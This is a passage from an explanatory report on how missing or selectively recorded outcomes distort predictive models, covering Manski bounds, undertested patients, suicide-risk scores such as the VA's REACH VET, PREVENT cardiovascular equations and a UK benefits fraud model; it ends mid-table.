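The right-hand column is easier to fix, because an agency that keeps the files of applicants it refused knows the mix of records among all applicants, though not among people who never applied.

Fairness checks also become less reliable, because error rates among selected people generally differ from those in the population, however large the dataset. Goel and colleagues deleted training records to imitate past refusals, left the test data complete, and ran several methods designed to make predictions fair. One method was meant to equalise false positive rates between groups. On census data, the gap between those rates was under 1 percentage point in the incomplete training set and more than 7 points in the complete test set.

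These results assume that the past decision did not change the outcome. That may be reasonable for a loan, but it is wrong for help that works. If rent support keeps a tenant housed, the file shows a good outcome, and a model may learn that tenants like this one don't need support.

### The range that needs no assumptions

Developers who can't recover the true rate of harm can still calculate limits on it. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a result that Manski published in 1989. Let s be the share of people with an outcome on file, r the rate of harm among them, and u the unknown rate among everyone else. Then

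true rate = s × r + (1 − s) × u

Since u lies between 0 and 1, the true rate lies between sr and sr + (1 − s). If an agency has outcomes for 70% of people and 2% of those came to harm, the true rate is between 1.4% and 31.4%.

The width of the range equals the share of people with no outcome on file, here 30 percentage points. Including ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the same share were missing. Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example from a US election poll in May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

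The range of possible true rates is also widest for the groups an agency knows least about. If a group's recorded rate is 2% and the agency has outcomes for 90% of its members, the true rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. If the agency has outcomes for only half of them, the true rate is between 1% and 51%.

Assumptions narrow the range, but people have to believe them. The table returns to the agency with outcomes for 70% of people.

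| Assumption about people with no outcome on file | True rate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 31.4% | Nothing further |
| None of them came to harm | 1.4% | The agency found every case |
| Their rate is no higher than the recorded rate | 1.4% to 2% | Staff reached the people at greatest risk |
| Their rate equals the recorded rate | 2% | Selection had nothing to do with risk |
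| Their rate is between half and five times the recorded rate | 1.7% to 4.4% | Evidence from outside the file supports these limits |

Labelling everyone without an outcome as safe therefore gives the lowest value in the range. The third assumption may suit a clinic where doctors order tests mainly for patients who look ill, but it is hard to defend for a service that people in crisis struggle to reach.

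The fourth assumption is a simple form of missing at random. Rubin argued that it becomes more believable as the file includes more background variables. Manski sees no general basis for this claim, since outcomes can be missing at random given a short list of variables but not given a longer one. Economists also developed selection models, which describe how some outcomes are observed and others are not. These models can also produce an exact figure, but only with strong assumptions of their own.

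Dominitz and Manski favour limits like those in the last row, which they call bounded variation. For polls, they suggest setting the limits by following up people who did not respond. An agency could set its limits in the same way, by following up people it has lost touch with.

### Patients whom doctors test less often

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean that doctors test one group of patients less often than another, and "undertesting" to mean that they do so even when the patients are at the same level of risk. A group that is healthier on average may need fewer tests, so disparate censorship doesn't prove undertesting.

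They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of US hospital records. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it shows disparate censorship but only suggests undertesting. Income may also affect testing. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, report that poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for certain diseases.

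The effect of undertesting on a model depends on which group is undertested. Chang and colleagues simulated two groups whose disease would have been perfectly predictable if everyone had been tested, and labelled untested patients as healthy. When the higher-risk group was undertested, the model ranked patients less well in that group than in the other, and the gap grew as doctors missed more cases. When the lower-risk group was undertested, the difference in AUC between the groups was at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases.

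A likely reason is that the same signs indicated disease in both groups, so the model could learn them from the well-tested group. In that case, a model can find patients whom doctors overlooked. This works less well if the disease looks different in the undertested group, as heart attacks can in women. In a second set of simulations, the gaps widened as the signs of disease became more different between the groups.

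### Right about the tested, wrong about the rest

A model can be well calibrated on recorded outcomes and still be badly wrong about people whose outcomes were never recorded. Suppose 1,000 people have identical files. The agency has outcomes for 700 of them, of whom 14 came to harm. It has no outcomes for the other 300, of whom 90 came to harm. The model predicts a 2% risk for everyone. This is exactly right for the 700, so the model will appear accurate in every test that uses their outcomes. But the actual rate is 30% among the other 300 and 10.4% across all 1,000.

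The model can even rank people in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a form of heart disease that the ECG doesn't show. Another 200 in the abnormal group have a form that it does show.

Doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they use chest pain and blood results to decide whom to test, and they test 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of those without it.

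| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Disease among tested patients | 90 of 180 (50%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Disease among untested patients | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

A model given only the ECG and trained on tested patients will assign a risk of 50% to patients with a normal ECG and 30% to those with an abnormal one. Both figures are correct for tested patients, but among untested patients the model ranks those with a normal ECG, whose risk is 1.2%, above those with an abnormal ECG, whose risk is 30%.

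In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this pattern in real data from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries. The label was whether doctors inserted a stent or performed bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770.

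For 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, the team checked whether patients had a major cardiovascular event in the next 30 days. About 12.7% did. The models' AUCs for predicting these events were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The two sets of AUCs are for different outcomes, and a cardiovascular event doesn't always mean doctors missed a blocked artery. But a second experiment makes it unlikely that the events were unpredictable. Schubert and colleagues trained other models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested patients. Models for three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Events followed 34.3% of visits in the tenth that this model scored lowest and 5.7% in the tenth it scored highest.

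A standard correction is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, this failed when the weights were based only on the model's inputs, but worked when they also included the information doctors used to decide whom to test. Developers seldom have that information. The team recommends predicting outcomes that the inputs can reveal and, where possible, checking the model on people who were never tested.

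### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Sometimes everyone has an outcome on file, but it measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The tool predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. An untreated illness costs the health system little, so sick people who went without care looked healthy in the data.

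*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White people are more likely to seek treatment, and so run up higher costs, than equally sick people from racial minorities, because access to care is unequal. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

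An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The paper tested a way to compare possible labels before building a model. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

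*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Counting illnesses instead of costs helps people who have been diagnosed but get little treatment. It does much less for people who never see a doctor, because they have neither bills nor diagnoses.

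### Homelessness measured by shelter use

Allegheny County gives rent support to tenants facing eviction. Tenants have to apply, and the county considers applications in the order it receives them. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to find tenants at high risk of homelessness, whether or not they have applied. Each month, the model selects the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from everyone with a recent eviction case.

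In a typical monthly group, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and 50 of them had not applied for help. The model identified 28% of the people the existing process had missed. A random list of 100 would have included 4% of them, and a ranking of tenants by how recently they had been homeless would have included 23%.

In all of these figures, homelessness means using a homelessness service, such as a shelter, within 12 months. People who sleep in cars, on friends' sofas or on the street count as housed unless they use a service. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most homeless people in the county use a service at some point, especially in winter, and that a 12-month window always includes a winter. In the county's latest one-day count, 83% of homeless people were in shelters.

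That supports their argument about people sleeping on the street, but much less so about people sleeping on other people's sofas, whom a one-day count can easily miss. The problem is probably worse in warmer places. Vajiac and colleagues suspect that it affected an earlier model for Los Angeles, where a low percentage of homeless people use county services.

The label also favours people whom services already know. The strongest predictors were past use of homelessness services and contact with mental health services. Among people who became homeless, the model had flagged 55% of those who had been homeless before and 4% of those who had not. About half were in the second group. Part of the difference arises because people facing homelessness for the first time have no history of it for the model to use. But the model also never learns from first-time cases that go unrecorded because the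 person stays with a friend, and nobody knows how many there are.

The choice of model could change who gets help. In one group of tenants, over 80% of those who received rent support under the existing process had never been homeless. The model's list would probably move support towards people with a history of homelessness. Vajiac and colleagues are considering separate models for people with and without that history, as well as additional data sources.

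The team also ran the model alongside the existing process for a year without acting on its predictions. Of the 100 people it listed, 22 used homelessness services, and 17 of those had neither applied for nor received support. These results confirm that the model can predict service use in new data, but they can't show how many of the other 78 lost their homes without using a service. The team planned a randomised trial to find out whether giving support based on the model's predictions prevents homelessness.

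### Finding out what happened to the others

The most direct remedy is to contact a random sample of the people whom past decisions left out. Suppose an agency covers 10,000 people and has no outcomes for 3,000 of them. It visits 200 of the 3,000 at random and learns that 20 came to harm. The rate among the 3,000 is then probably between 6% and 15%. If the recorded rate among the other 7,000 is 2%, the overall rate is between about 3% and 6%. Without the visits, it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%.

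Outreach can also miss people. If 50 of the 200 don't answer the door and 15 of the other 150 came to harm, the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%. People in crisis may be the least likely to answer, so repeated attempts to reach the same 200 can be more useful than a larger sample. *Hidden Tails* (2026) presents a method for deciding where to collect outcomes first. It ranks the options by how much uncertainty about the worst losses each new outcome would remove per unit of cost.

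Differences in how officials decide can provide some of the same information without new visits. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person turned away by one official might have been accepted by another. This works only if the way cases are assigned to officials is unrelated to risk. It can't help people who never apply or whom every official would turn away.

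Linking records can reveal outcomes that the agency did not see. Schubert and colleagues could expose the reversed rankings only because their data included later cardiovascular events and deaths among untested patients. Cross and colleagues recommend linking patients' records across health systems for a similar reason. Death records are probably the most complete, because deaths are registered whether or not the person sought care. Hospital records leave out people who never reach a hospital, and neither source covers someone who is sleeping in a car but has not died or been hospitalized.

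Knowledge from outside the data can also narrow the range of possible rates. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, estimated breast cancer risk for 54,746 women under 45 in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with cancer. Manski's formula gives a cancer rate between 1.5% and 50.5% for the whole group.

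The team fixed the overall cancer rate at 2%, based on national cancer statistics. This implies that about 1% of the untested women had cancer, but only 0.05% of them had a diagnosis on file. Without this constraint, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. Women under 50 are not routinely invited for screening in the UK, so the youngest women who had a mammogram were at unusually high risk.

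Balachandar and colleagues also assumed that certain features, such as a previous biopsy, affected testing only through a woman's risk of cancer. They made no such assumption about race, income, genetics or age. As a check, they looked at untested women who attended a later follow-up visit. Cancer was diagnosed in 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk and 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

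This is encouraging, although women who return for follow-up may differ from those who don't, and national statistics may not apply to a study of volunteers. The method is also harder to apply to welfare. Cancer registries supply a national rate, but no comparable figure exists for people staying on friends' sofas. Access to a service also often depends on much more than need.

Expert judgement can fill some of the remaining gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose adding labels to the training data where experts consistently make the same decision about similar cases. This helps if the experts agree because they are right, but it builds their mistakes into the model if they all overlook the same people. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers patients hospitalised after a cardiac arrest. If doctors end life support,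 nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, so the study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. The model can learn from those judgements, but no later record can confirm them.

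## Risk scores for patients with thin records

Models that predict suicide can take their labels from death records, which are unusually complete. Their inputs are less complete and come mostly from health records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and questionnaire answers. Patients with few entries give the model little information, no matter how high their risk is.

### Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity

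In 2021, researchers reported how well two models estimated the risk of suicide in the 90 days after an outpatient mental health visit. They used records of 13,980,570 visits by 1,433,543 patients at seven large US health systems between 2009 and 2017. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers built both models on visits by a random half of the patients and tested them on visits by the other half. These were past visits, so the scores did not affect anyone's care.

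The suicide rate was highest after visits by patients whose race or ethnicity was not recorded, and the models were much worse at predicting those deaths than deaths among White patients. Sensitivity in the table is the share of visits followed by suicide that the models ranked in the top 10% for predicted risk.

| | White patients | Race or ethnicity not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | 2.65 | 5.71 |
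| AUC, logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.640 |
| AUC, random forest | 0.812 | 0.676 |
| Sensitivity, logistic regression | 62.2% | 27.5% |
| Sensitivity, random forest | 52.8% | 29.3% |

Suicide was more common after visits by patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and the logistic regression was less sensitive for them. As a result, it missed about four visits followed by suicide for every 10,000 visits by these patients, compared with about one for every 10,000 by White patients.

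The models also did badly for two other groups. The logistic regression's sensitivity was 10% for Black patients, who had the lowest suicide rate (0.56 per 10,000 visits), and its AUC was 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. These figures are uncertain because suicide followed only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the dataset, and several of those visits could precede the same death. The result for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity is more certain because it is based on 313 visits followed by suicide. The confidence interval for their sensitivity, 21.0% to 34.7%, is far below the one for White patients, 59.2% to 65.0%.

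A blank under race or ethnicity may mean that the patient has had little contact with care. Clinics tend to collect these details at registration or over several appointments, so someone who comes once in a crisis and doesn't return may never give them. That person will also have few diagnoses, prescriptions or questionnaire scores on file. The low AUC fits this explanation. Everyone in the group has the same blank, so a model can rank them only by the rest of their records, which would be sparse.

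But other explanations are possible. Some patients may have declined to give their race because they distrusted the clinic, and distrust could also keep them from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Clinics with poor records may serve people at higher risk. Patients with no recorded race may also have had different risk factors from most patients in the training data. Comparing suicide rates and accuracy can't separate these causes, and it gives no reason to think that filling in a patient's race would make the patient safer or the prediction much better.

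### High scores go mostly to known patients

Even where the models work well, they mostly identify people whose files already contain warning signs. *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors* (Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,091,382 visits to mental health specialists, or to general medical clinics by patients with a mental health diagnosis. The researchers looked for three traditional risk factors in the previous 12 months: a self-harm diagnosis, an emergency visit with a mental health diagnosis, and a hospital stay with one.

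| Predicted risk of suicide death | Specialist visits with a risk factor on file | General medical visits with a risk factor on file |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 93% | 79% |
| Next 3% | 77% | 66% |
| Next 5% | 60% | 45% |

A clinician who opened the file could therefore have spotted most of the highest-risk patients without a model. An alert may still be useful when nobody has opened the file, and it probably adds most in general medical clinics, where 21% of the highest-scoring visits had no traditional risk factor on file. These percentages describe patients with high scores, so they don't show how many of the people who died had no warning signs on record.

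### Deaths long after the last appointment

A patient's last clinical record can be more than a year old by the time they die. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) used linked hospital, insurance and death records from Maryland. Of the 1,649,577 patients, 1,944 died by suicide between 2017 and 2020. The paper puts the share of those deaths that came more than 12 months after the person's last clinical encounter at roughly 34.5%, although its breakdown by time window implies just under 30%.

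Kitchen and colleagues suspect that many of these people had poor access to care. Some may have had care that the data missed, such as a clinic visit under Medicaid, because the insurance records covered only commercial plans. The team generally filled gaps in yes-or-no inputs with zeros, so the models treated an unrecorded condition as absent.

When the team counted suicides at any interval after the last encounter, instead of only those within 180 days, the share flagged by the hospital-records model fell from 17.5% to 14.0%. The share flagged by the insurance-claims model, which included prescriptions, rose from 33.7% to 46.5%. Recent use of care made a clearer difference. Among patients with an emergency visit on file, the hospital-records model flagged 28.1% of suicides and the claims model flagged 69.9%. This is partly because suicide is more common among these patients, so more of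 their scores exceed a fixed threshold.

The Maryland figures also leave out anyone with no hospital or insurance record. They may miss some suicides too, because medical examiners classify many suspected cases as "undetermined". Kitchen and colleagues' earlier work suggests that these cases disproportionately involve minority groups and people with limited access to care. Death records can therefore lack the correct outcome label for the same people whose input data are thin.

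Appleby and colleagues found that about three-quarters of people who die by suicide in the UK have had no contact with mental health services in the previous year. Even when people have had contact, it does not reliably reveal their risk. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* (Gibbons, 2024) reports that, among patients who died by suicide and had a completed risk assessment at their last contact, clinicians had rated 83% as having low or no risk.

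The wider English count includes everyone with a referral, so more of the people who died by suicide appear in it. *Suicide in people with severe mental health problems* (2026) reports that 59% of people aged 18 to 74 who died by suicide between 2022 and 2024 had an open referral in the five years before death, leaving 41% without one. Among those who died, 45% of men had no such referral, compared with 29% of women, although the suicide rate was about three times as high for men.

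People with a referral were 14.6 times as likely to die by suicide as everyone else. Higher scores for them would therefore be accurate on average, but a model would still miss many deaths because people without a referral make up about 90% of the age group. The same statistical report cites NHS England guidance that recommends moving away from static risk prediction towards assessment and safety planning with the patient.

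### When models work equally well across groups

Other studies have found more even performance. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes a test by Papini and colleagues on 1,408,682 past mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. The model predicted fatal and non-fatal attempts within 90 days. Its AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little across racial and ethnic groups.

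Sensitivity varied more across groups than AUC did. At a threshold that flagged 1% of visits not followed by an attempt, the model flagged 38% of visits followed by an attempt among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but 7% among patients whose race was "other" or unreported. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas an alert system uses one, so patients in groups with equal AUCs can have very different chances of getting an alert.

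Patients with other or unreported race also had the lowest rate of recorded attempts in this study, 4.6 per 1,000 visits. In the seven health systems, by contrast, patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate. The groups aren't identical, and a non-fatal attempt, unlike a death, usually goes on record only if someone treats or reports it. People with thin records may have had more attempts that nobody recorded.

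In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on patients for whom they expected both to fail. With the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe, they used past records of 16,835 adults at an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States. One model came from Vanderbilt University and the other from the Mental Health Research Network, a US research group. Only 1.1% of the visits in the network's own test data were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

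| | AUC for attempts within 90 days | AUC for deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mental Health Research Network model | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Existing screening | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The second model did much better than expected, while the existing screening identified none of the people who died. This is evidence against the assumption that a model will fail in any group that was scarce in its training data. The unit's records were fairly rich, with hospital, clinic and emergency visits, prescriptions from an on-site pharmacy, and suicide deaths from the tribe's own surveillance system. Good records may matter as much as how well the training data represented a group.

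The model's practical advantage was smaller than the AUCs suggest. To find 35% of the visits followed by an attempt, staff would have had to assess 50 flagged visits for each true case, compared with 39 under existing screening. The model could find 70%, but staff would then have had to assess 123 flagged visits for each true case. Only 18 of the 36 deaths followed a suitable visit within the previous 90 days. Because the model runs when a patient attends, it could not have prompted anyone to help the other 18 patients in that period.

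A model's predictions can be accurate on average even for patients with little recorded care. A set of models tested on about 4.2 million US veterans was well calibrated across levels of health care use, age, sex and race. Its AUC for suicide within two years was 0.73. Good calibration among patients who rarely used care means that their average predicted risk was about right, but it doesn't show that the models could identify which of them were in danger.

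### REACH VET in clinical use

Most of these results come from past data, but the VA has used suicide-risk scores in the routine care of US veterans since 2017, through a programme called REACH VET. Each month, a model scores every VA patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and each facility gets a list of the patients in its top 0.1%. A coordinator notifies the patient's clinician, who reviews the care plan and contacts the patient. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that by September 2021 staff had attempted outreach to 99% of flagged patients.

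Reports from the VA's own facilities identified only about one in three suicides among patients in its care, so the VA counts them from national death certificates instead. The risk model's inputs have no equivalent outside source. They cover the two years before each run, so a patient who stops attending gradually loses the entries that could produce a high score.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 6,277,109 patients had scores, and 179 of them died by suicide within 30 days. The model flagged 6,276 patients a month, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. Flagged patients died by suicide at 19.3 times the rate of other patients, but the model had not flagged 98.1% of those who died by suicide.

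Thin records are only part of the reason the list missed most deaths. A group of one patient in a thousand, at 19 times the usual risk, will account for only about 2% of deaths. A longer list would catch more people, but clinicians would have to review many more patients for each death they might prevent. Still, the list had room for all 179, so a model with better information could in principle have found far more of them without adding to clinicians' work.

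The model cannot flag most veterans who die by suicide, because about 61% have had no VA care in the previous year. At 3.4 a month, it would flag about 41 people a year in the month of their death, less than 1% of the roughly 6,400 veterans who die by suicide annually. The latest national figures suggest that veterans outside VA care need more attention. FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the suicide rate fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among those not enrolled.

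### Adding the missing risk factors

One remedy is to add inputs for needs the model leaves out. REACH VET's original model had no input for involvement with the criminal justice system, although veterans with such involvement have one of the highest suicide rates in VA care. The model still flagged many of these veterans, presumably because their health records contained other signs of risk. In Harris and colleagues' data, they made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of the flagged group.

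In *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tried to improve the model by retraining it on 2021 data to predict suicide or attempted suicide. Adding a flag for legal involvement made no difference. When they trained a version on legally involved veterans alone, the share of suicides and attempts it missed fell from 55.1% to 52.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They then added four factors suggested by clinicians: family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screen and past attempts that caused injury. The share missed rose slightly, to 53.6%.

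An extra input may add little to a model if other inputs already carry the same information, or if staff rarely make the entries it depends on. Meerwijk and colleagues identified family discord from diagnosis codes in the month before each run, so a veteran whose clinician discussed a divorce but entered no code would have counted as having no family discord. They suggest that other ways of measuring the same factors might work better.

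The VA has since made a larger change. The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom the Fuller Project, found that the model gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women, and that its 61 variables left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Later that year, Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reported that the VA was adding both factors.

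The new model, REACH VET 2.0, went into use in June 2025. It includes the two factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Its developers built it with 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it finds more cases than the old model and performs equitably across demographic groups.

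Including sexual trauma and partner violence in the VA's risk score improves it for women whose records mention them, but not for women who never told the VA. Equal performance across demographic groups doesn't show that the score works equally well for people with thin records, since each group contains people with full records too. Removing race as an input doesn't ensure this either, because the remaining inputs can still be more complete for some races than for others.

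### Whether the alerts save lives

A high risk score helps a patient only if the care that follows works. The first evaluation of REACH VET, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021), found that patients in the program completed more appointments, made more safety plans, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. They also had fewer documented suicide attempts, even though closer attention might have revealed more. It found no association between the program and deaths.

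*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) compared patients in the top 0.1% with those just below the threshold, before and after the programme began, and followed them for up to two years. It again found no association with suicide. At 24 months the estimated risk was 8% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may prevent some deaths that the study could not detect.

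These evaluations cover the older model, so they can't show whether REACH VET 2.0 does better. They also describe what happens to people with high scores. A veteran whose thin record produced a low score gets none of the extra appointments or safety planning that REACH VET adds, but can still get other VA suicide-prevention care.

### Scores that need fewer tests

Another response to thin records is to build models that need less information. In a study published in 2026, a two-question depression questionnaire predicted suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.80. Models with a comprehensive set of variables did only modestly better, at 0.85 to 0.88. Two questions are also easy to ask someone with no medical history on file. But suicidal thoughts are not the same outcome as suicide, and people don't always disclose them. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in the VA occurred among patients who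 had screened negative on a question about such thoughts.

The case for simpler models is easier to examine in heart disease, where a missing test can prevent a patient from getting a score. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease from facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and from blood tests for cholesterol and kidney function. Three US guidelines published in 2025 and 2026 rely on these equations. One uses a predicted risk of 7.5% as the threshold for starting certain drugs in adults with type 2 diabetes and related heart, kidney or metabolic problems.

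*The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the people who most need a risk score are missing the blood tests used to calculate it. In one large academic health system, 52% of cholesterol values were missing and only 31% of eligible patients had complete data. At the researchers' own institution, more than 90% of adults with documented stimulant use had no cholesterol result. Among low-income adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid, 72.6% of uninsured people received the cholesterol monitoring they needed, compared with 93.7% of insured people.

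The equations can still underestimate risk after researchers fill in the missing values. The errors in that academic system were worst for patients on Medicaid and those from the most deprived areas. In another study, PREVENT underestimated risk by 46% among Black adults aged 30 to 39. With an error of that size, a patient whose true risk is 10% would get a score of 5.4%, below the 7.5% threshold. The largest validation, with 6.4 million people, did not report calibration by race, insurance or deprivation.

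Harris, Bilker and colleagues doubt that imputation can solve the problem of missing blood tests, because whether a test is missing is probably related to the patient's risk. They also point out that more than 90% of the data used to build PREVENT came from a database of billing and health records, which may under-record heart attacks and strokes in disadvantaged groups. Complete blood tests would not correct that error, and a model without blood tests would not correct it either if developers trained it on the same outcomes.

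One proposal is a separate model for patients without laboratory results. It could use age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and current medication. Another is to add an indicator for whether laboratory results are available, since a missing test may be related to the patient's access to care. Developers would have to recheck the indicator whenever testing habits changed.

One objection to such a score is that patients would be better off with the blood tests, which can also diagnose high cholesterol or kidney disease. Harris, Bilker and colleagues also want wider testing, but argue that health services have pursued it for decades without closing the gap. A test can require another appointment, transport, childcare and time off work. A score at the first visit could help staff decide who needs a test that day. Some blood-pressure drugs would still require a test first,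 because they are unsafe to start without checking kidney function and potassium.

A model without blood tests will also miss some people. Two patients with the same body mass index can have very different cholesterol levels, and a person with undiagnosed kidney disease would get too low a score. Records of diabetes and medication also depend partly on contact with care. Someone who has not seen a doctor for ten years may have neither on file, however ill they are. Blood pressure, weight and smoking are safer inputs for these patients because a nurse can measure or ask about them on the spot.

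Developers' choice of training data matters as much as their choice of inputs. If they build the simpler model only from patients who had blood tests, it will reflect the people PREVENT already covers. Harris, Bilker and colleagues therefore want it built from all eligible patients, with accuracy reported separately for those missing at least one required test. So far they have developed a model of this kind for adults who use stimulants, which performed well in internal tests but still needs to be tested on patients from elsewhere.

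## Benefit decisions and audits without disability data

A benefits agency often doesn't know which claimants are disabled, so it can't report a model's accuracy separately for them, as a health service can for patients it knows have no blood test. A fraud model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) illustrates the problem.

Before DWP pays an advance on Universal Credit, the model estimates the risk of fraud in the request. Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, and those who can't cover their bills in the meantime can ask for an advance, which DWP recovers from later payments.

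### What happens to a request

The official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that learned from past advance requests and their outcomes. It takes in details of the new claim in real time and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP has withheld the record's entries on the training data, including the one headed "data completeness and representativeness". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model treats a gap in a claim as a zero, fills it in or uses the gap as information.

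A high score sends the request to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) analysed 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud tools and found that staff handling a flagged case either pay the claimant or ask them for more information.

The employee does not see a risk rating and is not told that the model made the referral. DWP also includes some requests that the model rated low-risk among the referrals. If staff decline an advance, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and DWP decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit.

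### What the 2025 assessment measured

DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP provided 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. The assessment found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud as a random control group. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had flagged.

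A ratio of three means little without the two refusal rates. Staff might refuse 60% of flagged requests and 20% of control requests, or 3% and 1%. In the second case, DWP would agree to pay 97 of every 100 flagged claimants.

DWP describes its control sample as an equal mix of requests that the model rated high-risk and low-risk. With that mix, the fraud rate among high-risk requests could be at most twice the rate in the sample, even if staff found no fraud in the low-risk half. Yet DWP reports a ratio of 2.9. It presumably reweighted the sample to match all requests, but the assessment does not explain how.

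The median delay doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. If 60 of 100 approved claimants got their money the next day and the other 40 waited two weeks, the median would be one day. The median also leaves out genuine claimants whose requests staff refused, some of whom may have needed help to find the right documents.

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP measured. UK equality law forbids discrimination based on these characteristics, which include disability. Claimants can answer optional equality questions when they apply, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give a usable answer, meaning something other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the claimants whom the model flagged had done so. DWP instead calculated age from dates of birth and added three comparisons based on information in the claim.

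Each number in the table is a ratio between two groups. A value of 2 in the third column means the model flagged the group twice as often as the comparison group. The last column compares how often staff refused payment after the model flagged a request.

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
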